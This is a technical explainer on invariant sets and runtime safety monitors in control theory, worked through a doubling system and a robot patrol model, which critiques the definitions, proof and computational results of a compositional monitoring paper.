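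Moving from inside the set to outside is more informative. By definition, no admissible command or allowed disturbance can cause such a move, so the model, one of its bounds or a measurement must be wrong. For example, if the halving system jumps from 4 to 5.2, something has added 3.2 to the halved value of 2, when the command could add at most 1. If the system starts inside an all-input set, a monitor that uses that set therefore detects only broken assumptions. It would not flag a patrolling robot that stands still and neglects the other regions, because standing still is an admissible command.

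A single bad command can take a system out of a controlled invariant set, even if no assumption is broken. *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states that a controller can guarantee the constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set. Outside the maximal one, no choice of commands can guarantee safety. Failure is then certain if there are no disturbances, as it was from 1.1 in the doubling system, but a system with disturbances may still avoid it, because the gust that would push a drone into a wall may never come. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Input Delays* (2020) makes this precise using the states from which disturbances can force the system into the unsafe set within $k$ steps.

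The verdict "healthy" is correspondingly weak for a controlled set. At $x = 0.9$ the doubling system is inside the set, but only commands between −1 and −0.8 keep it there. If the controller outputs 0, the state moves to 1.8, and no later command can bring it back into the set. A monitor can raise the alert in time only if it also receives the command. Rungger and Tabuada define, for each state, the commands that keep the next state in the maximal set whatever the disturbance. Any controller that always satisfies the constraints has to choose from these commands, which amount to the most permissive contract under which the whole controlled set is invariant.

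If the state leaves a set that is invariant under a contract, either the controller violated the contract or some other part of the model was wrong. Outside the maximal such set, failure is possible even if the controller keeps the contract. In the doubling example, a state of 0.7 can go to 0.9, 1.3, 2.1, 3.7 and 6.9, breaking the limit at the fifth step although every command satisfies the contract. A backup controller could still prevent this, because 0.7 lies within the controlled set $[-1, 1]$ and a full-strength push moves the state to 0.4. The backup has to act at 0.7 or 0.9, since 1.3 is outside the controlled set. Engineers who compute both sets can see how much time there is to intervene.

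### From target tubes to barrier functions

Control theorists first studied these sets as a design problem. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback guaranteed to keep an uncertain system in a specified region for a limited period. Bertsekas extended the problem to unlimited time a year later. Designers at the time usually kept a system near a desired point by penalizing deviations from it. Bertsekas instead specified a region, and needed to know only the range of each uncertain quantity, not its probabilities.

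In the 1972 paper, a region is "infinitely reachable" if feedback can keep the state in it forever from at least one starting state, and "strongly reachable" if feedback can do so from every starting state in it. A strongly reachable region is now called a controlled invariant set. Bertsekas proved that a region is infinitely reachable exactly when it contains a strongly reachable set, and identified the largest such set. The paper also shows that if a control law that changes over time can keep the state inside, so can one that depends only on the current state. This is convenient for monitoring, because a monitor can check whether the system is in the set from the current state alone.

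Blanchini and Miani (2008) recall in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* that engineers abandoned such methods because the calculations were too heavy for the computers of the time. The subject had grown by the end of the century, and Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999), with 178 references, covers its uses in constrained control, robustness analysis and optimization. Nenchev and Sotiriadis cite the survey as the source for their own sets. Nagumo's theorem is the basic tool for systems that move continuously instead of in steps. Roughly, a closed set is invariant if the motion at its edge never points outwards. The car under full braking passes this test because its state moves along the edge.

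Starting in 1976, mathematicians developed a parallel theory called viability theory. A state is viable if at least one path from it satisfies the constraints forever, and the viability kernel is the set of all viable states. Without disturbances, the viability kernel is the maximal controlled invariant set. Its all-input counterpart is the invariance kernel, the set of states from which every path satisfies the constraints forever.

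Hamilton–Jacobi methods give each state a number instead of a yes-or-no answer about whether it is in the set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from an unsafe region and the disturbance tries to drive it in. The value function gives the safety margin that results when both play as well as they can. A state with a negative margin is effectively unsafe even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In the paper's example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the second aircraft's movements count as the disturbance. In the doubling system, let the margin be $5 - |x|$ after three steps of the best control. It is 2.4 from a state of 1.2 and −0.8 from 1.6, so no control can keep $|x|$ within 5 for three steps from 1.6. From 1.2 the margin turns negative after five steps. The method gives a controlled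 set when the command is chosen to maximize the margin, and the all-input set when the command is chosen to minimize it.

A control barrier function turns a set into a rule for the next command. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the set and negative elsewhere, and require that it never fall too fast, for instance

$$h(x^+) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

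If, from each state in the set, some admissible command meets this requirement against every allowed disturbance, the set is controlled invariant. With $h(x) = 1 - |x|$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the doubling system at $x = 0.5$ needs a command of −0.25 or lower. A safety filter built on this rule would change a command of 0 to −0.25 and leave −0.6 unchanged. Nenchev and Sotiriadis acknowledge that such filters guarantee safety with little intervention, but note that the filters may not suit a black box because they need access to the control loop.

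### One name for two different sets

Nenchev and Sotiriadis call their set a "robust controlled invariant set". In most of the literature, including Rungger and Tabuada and Decardi-Nelson and Liu, that name means that some command exists that keeps the next state inside the set. The definition in the patrol paper instead requires the next state to stay inside for all admissible inputs. The paper's predecessor set formula and the informal explanation in its introduction have the same requirement, so the wording of the definition is not an isolated error. Such a set is usually called "robust positively invariant", with the commands counted among the disturbances. The table lists the main alternatives.

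| Kind of set | Other names | Names for the maximal set |
|---|---|---|
| All-input | robust positively invariant, strongly invariant | invariance kernel |
| Controlled | robust controlled invariant, viable, strongly reachable | viability kernel, discriminating kernel, infinite reachable set |

The word "strongly" appears in both rows, so it doesn't show which kind of set an author means. The formula is a more reliable guide, because "for all" before the command marks an all-input set and "there exists" marks a controlled one. An engineer who relies on the name alone and runs standard software for robust controlled invariant sets will get a different set from the one Nenchev and Sotiriadis define. For the doubling system, the software would return $[-1, 1]$, whereas their definition gives the empty set.

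## Computing an invariant set before deployment

For the doubling system, $x^+ = 2x + u$, a short argument about one variable was enough to find the maximal invariant sets. With more variables, a computer finds them by elimination. It starts with all the permitted states and deletes each one from which no available input keeps the next state in the set. It then repeats the test on the remaining states, because deleting some states can leave others with no next state in the set.

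### The fixed-point iteration

Each round uses the predecessor set of the current set $S$. It has two versions, one for controlled sets and one for all-input sets:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\exists}(S) = \{x : \exists u \in U,\ \forall w \in W,\ f(x,u,w) \in S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\forall}(S) = \{x : \forall u \in U,\ \forall w \in W,\ f(x,u,w) \in S\}$$

With $D$ as the set of permitted states, the iteration is

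$$S^{(0)} = D, \qquad S^{(k+1)} = D \cap \mathrm{Pre}(S^{(k)}).$$

In the controlled version, the intermediate set $S^{(k)}$ contains the states from which a controller can satisfy the requirements for at least $k$ more steps. In the all-input version, it contains the states from which no input sequence can violate the requirements within $k$ steps. If a round deletes nothing, so that $S^{(k+1)} = S^{(k)}$, the iteration has reached a fixed point and can stop. The remaining set is invariant because every state in it passes the test. It is also maximal because the iteration never deletes a state that belongs to an invariant set.

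In the doubling system, the permitted states are $|x| \le 5$ and the commands are $|u| \le 1$. Suppose the current set has half-width $c$. In the controlled test, a command can bring the next state 1 closer to zero, so a state passes if $2|x| - 1 \le c$, and the new half-width is $(c+1)/2$. In the all-input test, the command may push the next state 1 farther from zero, so a state passes only if $2|x| + 1 \le c$, and the new half-width is $(c-1)/2$.

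| Round | Controlled half-width | All-input half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | empty |
| 4 | 1.25 | empty |

The all-input calculation ends in the third round, when the formula gives −0.25 and no state passes. The controlled half-width after $k$ rounds is $1 + 4/2^k$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the controlled calculation never ends. This problem is common. Rungger and Tabuada note that the iteration can run forever even for linear systems without disturbances and with simple convex limits on states and commands. It is certain to end in some special cases, such as when all the limits are boxes in a particular standard coordinate system.

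### Polytopes and switching rules

A computer cannot test infinitely many states one at a time, so it works with whole regions of states, usually polytopes. A polytope is a bounded region with flat faces, which the program stores as a list of linear inequalities. If the motion is linear, the predecessor set of a polytope is another polytope.

Rungger and Tabuada describe the steps for the controlled version. The program first shrinks $S$ by the size of the disturbance, so that if the next state would be in the smaller set without the disturbance, it is still in $S$ with it. The program then collects all pairs $(x, u)$ that lead into the smaller set and projects them onto the state variables, keeping every $x$ that appears in at least one pair. In the first round for the doubling system, which has no disturbance, the pairs with $|2x + u| \le 5$ and $|u| \le 1$ form a parallelogram whose projection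 onto the $x$ axis runs from −3 to 3. The all-input version needs no projection, since the program shrinks $S$ by the effect of the commands as well. It reduces $[-5, 5]$ to $[-4, 4]$, and $2x$ is in that interval when $x$ is between −2 and 2.

The patrolling robot needs more than one polytope because its uncertainty follows different rules inside and outside an observation square. A single list of linear inequalities always describes a convex region. The area around the square is not convex, so a program splits it into four rectangles, one on each side.

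For example, the computation of the controlled set for the first region, with the worst-case factors of 0.80 and 1.15, starts with an uncertainty limit of 4 at every position. The first round lowers the limit outside the square to $4/1.15 = 3.48$, because uncertainty grows once before the robot can arrive. The second lowers it to 3.02 wherever the robot needs at least two steps to reach the square. The sixth round sets a limit of 1.73 for the furthest positions. Later rounds change nothing, because no position in the workspace is more than six steps from the square. The resulting set is a non-convex union of seven boxes, shaped like a stepped pyramid with its highest step over the square.

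Unions add computation to each round because the program has to combine every piece of the current set with every switching rule, which can multiply the number of pieces. In the all-input version, a robot near the border between two pieces may end up in either, depending on the command. The program therefore has to check that the pieces together cover all the possible next positions, even if no single piece covers them all.

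The number of variables matters even more. One region requires three variables, two for position and one for uncertainty, so a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points. Ten regions require twelve variables, and the grid has $10^{24}$ points. Polytopes avoid the grid, but Nenchev and Sotiriadis state that the time and storage needed to compute with them also grow exponentially in the worst case. In their example, adding the second region raised the computing time from seconds to almost an hour. But when Rungger and Tabuada computed sets for a model aircraft with four variables and up to ten obstacles, using a single processor core, the number of inequalities did not grow exponentially from round to round.

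### Algorithm 1 of the patrol paper

Nenchev and Sotiriadis give the procedure for one region in Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the workspace, the speed limit, the region's centre and size, the uncertainty limit, the worst-case factors, the time step, a tolerance and a maximum number of rounds.

- **Line 1** divides the workspace into the observation square and everything outside it. These areas are the "guards", which determine the rule that applies.
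- **Line 2** states the motion rule and the two worst-case rules for uncertainty.
- **Line 3** sets the starting set to all combinations of a position in the workspace, an uncertainty between 0 and the limit, and an admissible command. Including the command lets a monitor use it if it is available.
- **Lines 4 and 5** start the loop and compute the predecessor set under each rule, then intersect the two results.
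- **Line 6** removes anything outside the starting set.
- **Lines 7 to 9** end the loop if the set has stopped changing, or if the old and new sets differ by less than the tolerance.
- **Lines 10 and 11** remove redundant inequalities and pieces, and return the union of polytopes.

Line 5 works if each predecessor set contains every state that satisfies "if this rule applies here, the next state lies in $S$". A position outside the square then passes the observed test automatically. Equivalently, a program can restrict each result to the area where its rule applies and take the union. If each predecessor set contained only positions where its own rule applies, their intersection would be empty after one round, because the robot is never both inside and outside the square. If the program ignored the guards, every state would have to pass the test for an unobserved region, even while the robot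 was observing it.

The words "for all" in the paper's predecessor formula cause a second problem. The workspace is 3.5 metres wide, and a command can move the robot 0.6 metres towards either wall. Each round after the first therefore removes a 0.6-metre strip along every wall, and no position is left after the fourth. Even if the walls stop the robot and reaching one does not count as a failure, the robot may stay away from the region indefinitely. Any positive uncertainty then grows past 4, so only states with an uncertainty of exactly zero remain.

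Nenchev and Sotiriadis nevertheless report sets of 12 and 18 polytopes for the two regions. Their program must therefore have computed something other than the fixed point of the formula as written. It may have used the controlled version, treated the workspace differently, or stopped after a limited number of rounds. They don't say which, and the difference affects what an alert means. An all-input set from a limited number of rounds would still be useful. After five rounds, with walls that stop the robot, the set would only include states where an unobserved region's uncertainty is at most $4/1.15^5 = 1.99$. An alert would then mean that the region's uncertainty could exceed its limit within five seconds.

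### Sets that are too large or too small

If the monitor uses too large an approximation of the maximal set, it can miss exits from the maximal set, but it raises no alerts while the system is still inside that set. If the approximation is too small, the monitor misses no exits but raises needless alerts.

Stopping the iteration early gives a set that is too large. After four rounds, the controlled set for the doubling system has a half-width of 1.25, so a monitor using it would report a state of 1.2 as healthy. From that state, the system exceeds the limit at the fifth step even under the best possible control. The intermediate sets are also not invariant in general, so they do not give a controller a way to stay inside.

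The tolerance in line 7 has the same effect, and a small tolerance does not guarantee a small error. For example, the system $x^+ = 1.001x$ has no commands or disturbances, and its limit is $|x| \le 5$. Every state except zero eventually exceeds the limit, so the maximal set contains only zero. The first round reduces the half-width from 5 to 4.995. With a tolerance of 0.01, the program would stop there and return almost the entire permitted range.

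To save memory, Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest replacing the union with a single polytope that encloses it and tracking the gap between the two. The replacement also makes the set larger. In the stepped pyramid, a robot 1.25 metres to the right of the observation square needs three steps to reach it, and its uncertainty limit is 2.63. The smallest convex shape around the pyramid would raise that limit to at least 3.16. If the robot starts there with an uncertainty of 3.1, its uncertainty passes 4 after two steps, one step before it reaches the square.

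Several methods produce a set that is invariant but smaller than the largest possible one. For linear systems without disturbances, a program can start from the state zero and repeatedly add the states that a controller can steer into the current set. For the doubling system, the set's half-width grows from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. Each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the program can stop after any step.

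Rungger and Tabuada propose a method that also allows disturbances. It adds an imaginary disturbance of size $\rho$ to the model, runs the usual iteration from the outside, and stops once every state in the old set is within $\rho$ of the new one. The new set is then invariant for the real system, because the margin for the imaginary disturbance covers whatever the last round removed. For the doubling system, $\rho = 0.5$ gives a half-width of 0.78 after four rounds, and $\rho = 0.1$ gives 0.96 after six. A monitor using the first set would raise an alert at 0.9, although the controller could still hold the state there. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) notes that the outer sets from its main algorithm are of little use for designing controllers, and then uses a similar stopping rule for nonlinear systems.

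Errors in the permitted states also carry through to the result. Nenchev and Sotiriadis remark that engineers can describe the free space around known obstacles with convex cells that omit some of it, and that this "preserves soundness". The paper defines a sound monitor as one that raises no false alarms relative to the full-system set. Omitting free space makes $D$ smaller, which makes every later set smaller or leaves it unchanged. A robot in an omitted strip beside a wall may then trigger an alert while it is still in the true maximal set, which is a false alarm under this definition. The approximation preserves completeness instead, since the monitor still misses no exits. The remark would be correct if "sound" had its other common meaning, that a monitor misses nothing.

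The paper's discussion section adds that alerts within the covered area "remain sound but can be conservative", so false alarms can occur there too. For example, if the cells leave out a narrow doorway and the detour takes two extra steps, the uncertainty limit behind the doorway falls by a factor of $1.15^2$, or about 1.32, even at positions that the cells cover.

### Grids, neural networks and monotone systems

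Polytopes suit linear motion with flat boundaries. For a car that steers or an aircraft that turns, engineers often calculate the Hamilton–Jacobi safety margin at each point of a grid. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a program for graphics processors that is fast enough to repeat this calculation while a robot is moving. It solves a pursuit problem with four variables in 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, but takes 222 milliseconds with 51 points per variable, which is too slow for a controller that acts 30 times per second. Weekly and Bayen describe four variables as the limit, because their program reduces the time per point but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

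Computation time depends heavily on the grid and the program. The experiments in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) needed over 38 hours and 719 megabytes for a three-variable model of a car on a race track. A six-variable model took over 115 hours even on a coarser grid, and the resulting controller crashed before completing three laps because values interpolated between the grid points were too imprecise.

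A grid calculation approaches the true set as the grid becomes finer, but on any given grid the computed set may be too large or too small. In the four-variable problem, the unsafe region that Weekly and Bayen computed was at first 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than that of a reference program. After they matched two numerical settings, the difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less. If the smaller region is the inaccurate one, a monitor based on it misses failures. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) resolves this uncertainty by calculating guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the margin. The bounds remain valid even if the program stops early. The tests covered systems with up to five variables.

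A neural network can replace the grid when there are more variables. It learns the safety margin as a function of the state, but its output must be checked because it may be wrong anywhere. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, draw random states that the network classifies as safe and simulate each one under the network's own controller. If any run fails, they raise the margin required for "safe" to the highest margin the network predicted for a failing state, and draw again. This usually takes three or four rounds. If none of the 75,683 samples in the last round fails, at most 0.1 per cent of the remaining set is unsafe, with at most a $10^{-16}$ chance that this guarantee is wrong.

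They applied the method to a rocket landing problem with six variables and a problem with nine variables in which three cars avoid one another. For the cars, the check removed 26 per cent of the set that the network had rated as safe, so a monitor would raise more alerts. The guarantee covers a limited period, and the method does not yet handle worst-case disturbances. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, compute a cautious set before deployment and refine it near the system's current state during operation. This recovers some of the states that such a check discards.

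Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, replace the statistical check with a proof. An optimization program searches for a state that the network accepts even though it breaks a requirement or leads out of the accepted set. If the program proves that no such state exists, the set is invariant without exceptions. Otherwise, training continues with the counterexample. Their safety filter prevented all violations in tests with a small physical racing car. However, the proof covers one fixed backup controller and a second neural network that models the car's motion, so it applies to the real car only if that model is exact throughout the set. A monitor that detected an exit from the set would also show only that this backup had lost its guarantee, and another controller might still keep the car safe.

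Some systems, called monotone, have an order that makes exact calculation much faster. In adaptive cruise control, a larger gap to the car in front is never worse, and neither is a lower speed of one's own, so a gap that is safe at 25 metres per second is also safe at 20 with everything else unchanged. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to avoid visiting every grid cell. The method arranges the grid in columns along one variable. The safe cells in each column form an unbroken run from one end, so the program stores only the length of the run. It finds the new length in each round by repeatedly halving the range in which the boundary can lie, and a graphics processor handles many columns at once.

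| Method | Variables | Grid cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi (Weekly and Bayen) | 3 | $1.3 \times 10^5$ | 9 ms |
| | 3 | $1.0 \times 10^6$ | 102 ms |
| | 4 | $9.2 \times 10^5$ | 16 ms |
| | 4 | $6.8 \times 10^6$ | 222 ms |
| Monotone (Sonmez and colleagues) | 3 | $10^9$ | 17–42 ms |
| | 3 | $10^{14}$ | 8–70 s |
| | 5 | $10^9$ | 143 ms |
| | 5 | $10^{11}$ | 4.9 s |

The two groups ran different problems on different graphics cards, but the gap in the number of cells is far too large to be due to hardware. The monotone method also gives a stronger guarantee, because it finds the exact maximal controlled invariant set of the grid model. That model overestimates where the system may go next, so coarse cells cause needless alerts rather than missed failures. Memory still limits the method because the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of variables.

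In a simulated left turn across traffic, Sonmez and colleagues recomputed sets with $10^{10}$ cells whenever the measured speed of an oncoming car changed enough, taking 62 to 77 milliseconds on average. An engineer could therefore update a monitor's set during operation when a bound in the model turns out to be wrong. However, the simulated car had no formal safety guarantee, because its controller heavily penalized leaving the set but did not forbid it.

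The patrol model has the necessary order in its uncertainty but not in its position, because a step towards one region may be a step away from another. The column idea should still work along the uncertainty axis, with one uncertainty limit stored for each position. The stepped pyramid is a table of these limits, which represents a set in three variables as a map of the floor with a limit at each point.

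## Replacing the full invariant set with one small set per part

A floor map with uncertainty limits can store the invariant set for one region, but the full-system set gains a variable with every region added. Nenchev and Sotiriadis therefore compute a small set for each region, and their monitor raises an alert if the state lies outside at least one of them. They prove that, under three conditions, this compositional monitor gives the same verdict for every state as one that uses the full-system set.

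### Projection and recombination

With two regions, a full state consists of the robot's position $x$ and the uncertainties $z_1$ and $z_2$. Projecting it onto one region's variables means dropping the other region's uncertainty:

$$\Pi_1(x, z_1, z_2) = (x, z_1), \qquad \Pi_2(x, z_1, z_2) = (x, z_2).$$

The projection of a set contains the projections of all its states. The reverse step starts from the per-part sets $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$ and collects every full state whose projections lie in both:

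$$\hat{\mathcal{S}} = \{(x, z_1, z_2) : (x, z_1) \in \mathcal{S}_1 \text{ and } (x, z_2) \in \mathcal{S}_2\}.$$

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) describe this geometrically in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*. They extend each small set in the direction of the variable it lacks, which turns a flat shape into a beam, and keep only the region where the beams overlap.

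The small sets are easiest to recombine when the parts share nothing. Decardi-Nelson and Liu prove that the full set is then the product of the small ones. For two independent copies of the doubling system, each with its own input, each controlled set is $[-1, 1]$, so the full set is the square $[-1, 1]^2$. The patrol regions are less separate because they share the robot's position and commands.

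The five-round all-input set described earlier, which warns of any failure possible within five seconds, is an example of a combined set for the patrol. If walls stop the robot, the set for one region has three levels.

| Robot's position | Highest uncertainty in the set |
|---|---|
| Within 0.1 metres of the region's centre along both axes | 4 |
| Elsewhere in the observation square | 2.86 |
| Outside the square | 1.99 |

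A robot outside the square may stay outside for all five seconds, in which case its uncertainty doubles. From most positions inside, it can exit after one second of observation, and its uncertainty then grows for the other four. Near the centre, it needs two steps to exit, and the extra second of observation makes even a starting uncertainty of 4 safe.

When the robot is at the centre of region 1, the combined set therefore allows $z_1$ up to 4 and $z_2$ up to 1.99. In the gap between the squares, it allows both up to 1.99. The allowed pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ form a rectangle at every position, so two maps of the floor describe a set in four variables.

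Not every set has this form. Suppose that, at some position, a set contains exactly the pairs with $z_1 + z_2 \le 4$. Each projection then allows any value from 0 to 4, and recombining the projections gives a square that includes the pair $(4, 4)$, which is not in the original set. Recombining the projections always keeps every state in the original set, but it can add others.

### Proposition 1 and its proof

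Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the full-system set. Proposition 1 of the patrol paper is that $\mathcal{S} = \hat{\mathcal{S}}$ if three conditions hold:

- (i) The next value of each $z_i$ depends only on its current value and on whether the robot is observing region $i$, and not on the uncertainty of any other region.
- (ii) The full system and every per-part model use the same workspace and the same set of admissible inputs $U$.
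- (iii) They also use the same observation sets and the same bounds on the growth and decay factors.

Nenchev and Sotiriadis include the current command in the state. The steps below leave it out, which shortens the proof without changing the argument.

The proof first shows that every state in the full-system set is in the combined set, or $\mathcal{S} \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{S}}$.

1. Take any $(x, z_i)$ in the projection $\Pi_i(\mathcal{S})$. Some values of the other uncertainties complete it to a full state in $\mathcal{S}$.
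2. Apply any command in $U$ and any factors within the bounds. The next full state is in $\mathcal{S}$, because $\mathcal{S}$ is all-input invariant.
3. Project this next state onto region $i$. By condition (i), the values chosen for the other uncertainties make no difference to the result. By conditions (ii) and (iii), region $i$'s own model gives the same next state. That state therefore lies in $\Pi_i(\mathcal{S})$.
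4. This makes $\Pi_i(\mathcal{S})$ an all-input invariant set for region $i$. The per-part set $\mathcal{S}_i$ is the largest such set, so it contains $\Pi_i(\mathcal{S})$.
5. The same holds for every region, so every state in $\mathcal{S}$ is in $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$.

It remains to show that the combined set contains nothing else, or $\hat{\mathcal{S}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$.

1. Take any full state in $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$. Its projection $(x, z_i)$ lies in $\mathcal{S}_i$ for every region $i$.
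2. Choose any command $u$ in $U$ and any factors within the bounds. There is only one robot, so the same $u$ applies to every region.
3. **This line uses "for every input".** No command in $U$ can take region $i$'s state out of $\mathcal{S}_i$, so the chosen $u$ cannot do so either. The next state $(x + uT_s,\ \gamma_i z_i)$ is in $\mathcal{S}_i$ for every $i$.
4. By condition (i), these states fit together into the next state of the full system, which is therefore in $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$.
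5. This makes $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$ an all-input invariant set for the full system. $\mathcal{S}$ is the largest such set, so it contains $\hat{\mathcal{S}}$.

If the per-part sets guaranteed only that *some* command works, region 1 might stay within its set only if the robot went left, and region 2 only if it went right, so the marked line would fail. Guaranteeing that *every* command works rules out this conflict, because every command keeps both regions within their sets exactly when every command keeps region 1 within its set and every command keeps region 2 within its set.

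The proof compares maximal sets, but the equality also holds after each round of the iteration. The permitted states are a combination of per-part sets because each region has its own limit. If the sets in one round combine exactly, so do their all-input predecessor sets, for the reason just given. This matters because, as explained earlier, the paper's predecessor formula eventually leaves almost no states in the running example. Proposition 1 is then true but of little use, because both monitors raise an alert almost everywhere. The five-second sets are more useful, and they also combine exactly if engineers run the same number of rounds for every region.

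A per-part set may still be larger than the projection of the full-system set. *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations* (2020) points this out for a general class of systems. In the patrol model the two coincide, because any state in $\mathcal{S}_i$ can be extended to a state in $\mathcal{S}$ by setting the other uncertainties to zero. They would differ if region 2 had a limit of 1 and its uncertainty never fell below 0.6. Five seconds of absence would then raise that uncertainty from 0.6 to 1.2, above the limit, so neither region 2's five-second set nor the full set would contain any position outside region 2's square. Region 1's set would still cover the whole floor, so passing one region's check does not show that the full system is within its set.

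### Related results in continuous time

Many compositional methods prove only that the whole system is safe if every part stays in its own set. That guarantees safety, but the combined set may be much smaller than the full one, and a monitor using it would raise needless alerts. In *Invariance is Compositional for Continuous-time Systems*, Cherkaoui Dekkaki, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalence, and they know of no earlier one for interconnected systems in continuous time. Under their theorem, if an engineer chooses a set for each part, the product of these sets is invariant for the whole system exactly when each set is invariant for its own part, whatever its neighbours do within theirs. Proposition 1 applies only when the parts do not influence one another, but it covers the largest invariant sets and does not assume that the full-system set is a combination of smaller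 ones.

Chen and colleagues had already proved a very similar result in 2016 for parts that share some states and commands. Some sequence of commands can lead from a given state to failure in at least one part within a given period if and only if such a failure is possible from that state in one of the parts analyzed alone. All other states are safe under every command for that period, as in the five-second example.

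### What goes wrong without each condition

The five-second limits give a small test case for each condition. In the first, smoke from region 1 adds a tenth of $z_1$ to $z_2$ every second, which violates condition (i). The robot is in the gap and both uncertainties are 1.9, so both per-part sets contain the state. If the robot stays there, $z_2$ reaches 4.5 after four seconds. The next value of $z_2$ is no longer $\gamma_2 z_2$, so the next states of the two parts do not fit together as step 4 of the second half requires. Nenchev and Sotiriadis suggest computing one set for coupled regions together, which takes more computation.

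Condition (ii) fails if an engineer computes region 2's set for a top speed of 0.3 metres per second when the robot can reach 0.6. Suppose the robot is 0.2 metres from the centre of region 2 and $z_2$ is 3.5. At the lower speed, the robot needs two steps to leave the square, so region 2's set allows values up to 4. At its real top speed, it can leave in one step, and $z_2$ may reach 4.3 after four seconds. The marked line fails because $\mathcal{S}_2$ is not invariant under a command of 0.6. The workspace must also match, because if the model for region 1 covered only the left half of the floor, every trip to region 2 would set off an alert.

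For condition (iii), suppose region 2's model uses an observation square with a half-side of 0.9 metres, while the full model uses 0.7. A robot 0.8 metres from the centre then counts as observing the region in region 2's model but not in the full model. If $z_2$ is 2.5, the state is below region 2's limit of 2.86 but above the full model's limit of 1.99 at that position. In the full model, $z_2$ can reach 4.4 after four seconds.

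The compositional monitor would miss the danger in the smoke, speed and observation examples. The opposite errors, such as too high a speed or too small an observation square, would shrink the per-part sets and cause false alarms.

The proof also requires the permitted states to be defined by a separate limit for each region. Suppose the mission also failed when the total uncertainty exceeded 6. If both uncertainties are 1.9 in the gap, five seconds of absence raise each to 3.8. Each is still under its own limit, but the total is 7.6, and neither per-part model can represent a limit on the total. *Sparse decompositions of nonlinear dynamical systems and applications to moment-sum-of-squares relaxations* states a corresponding assumption explicitly, while the patrol paper includes it in the definition of the permitted states rather than among the three conditions.

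### Agreement with the full-system monitor

Nenchev and Sotiriadis conclude that the compositional monitor is sound and complete with respect to $\mathcal{S}$. The first half of the proof rules out false alarms, and the second half rules out misses. Both results are relative to the full-system monitor, so they don't guarantee that the compositional monitor will catch every real failure.

As with the car on ice, an error in the model can make both monitors report "healthy" shortly before a failure. Both can also raise an alert when no failure follows. For example, both raise an alert if $z_1$ is 2.1 and the robot is halfway between the regions, but a robot that heads straight for region 1 arrives before its uncertainty passes 2.8.

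Combining the two properties is much harder for monitors that judge whole runs. Aceto and colleagues consider monitors whose verdicts are final, and runs that may be finite or infinite. They prove that such a monitor can be sound and detect every satisfying and violating run only if the monitored property holds for all runs or for none. For any other property, the monitor would have to give a final verdict before the run began. The patrol monitor avoids this problem because it judges only the current state and can change its verdict at the next step.

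The uncertainty limit also makes the patrol requirement easier to monitor. A rule that the robot must eventually return to each region has the same form as "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* gives as an example of an unmonitorable requirement. A later event could contradict any verdict on such a rule. The limit of 4 replaces "eventually" with a deadline, so a monitor can detect when the robot misses it.

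### What the small sets save

Nenchev and Sotiriadis computed all three sets for the running example on a general-purpose laptop.

| Set | State variables | Modes | Polytopes | Vertices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 72 | 2.4 s |
| Region 2 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 108 | 3.4 s |
| Full system | 4 | 3 | 610 | 9,280 | 3,319 s |

Computing the two small sets took 5.8 seconds in total, about 570 times faster than the 55 minutes for the full set. The calculations also included the two components of the command, so the programs handled five variables for each region and six for the full system. Without the simplification to three modes, the full model would have needed at least seven variables.

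These figures show how much less computation the small sets need, but not that combining them gives the full set. Pairing each of the 12 polytopes for region 1 with each of the 18 for region 2 describes the combined set with at most 216 polytopes, while the direct calculation returned 610 for what should be the same set. The program may have cut the full set into more pieces than necessary, or the two sets may differ. The paper does not specify which iteration the program ran. The sets must be equal if it ran the all-input iteration with the same number of rounds each time, but the proof does not apply if it computed controlled sets.

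An engineer could help settle this by drawing random states from the permitted set and comparing the two monitors' verdicts on each. If 4,603 draws produced no disagreement, the sampling formula given earlier would give 99 per cent confidence that the monitors differ on at most 0.1 per cent of states.

Chen and colleagues compared the sets from the direct and decomposed calculations for a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state variables are its two position coordinates and its heading. They computed the states from which the car will be inside a square obstacle half a second later, however it steers. The decomposition has one part for each position coordinate, and both parts include the heading. When they superimposed the two sets, they could not tell them apart. With 251 grid points per variable, the direct calculation took about 80 minutes and the decomposed one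 about 30 seconds. This speedup roughly matches the reduction in grid points, from 15.8 million in the full grid to 126,000 in the two small ones combined.

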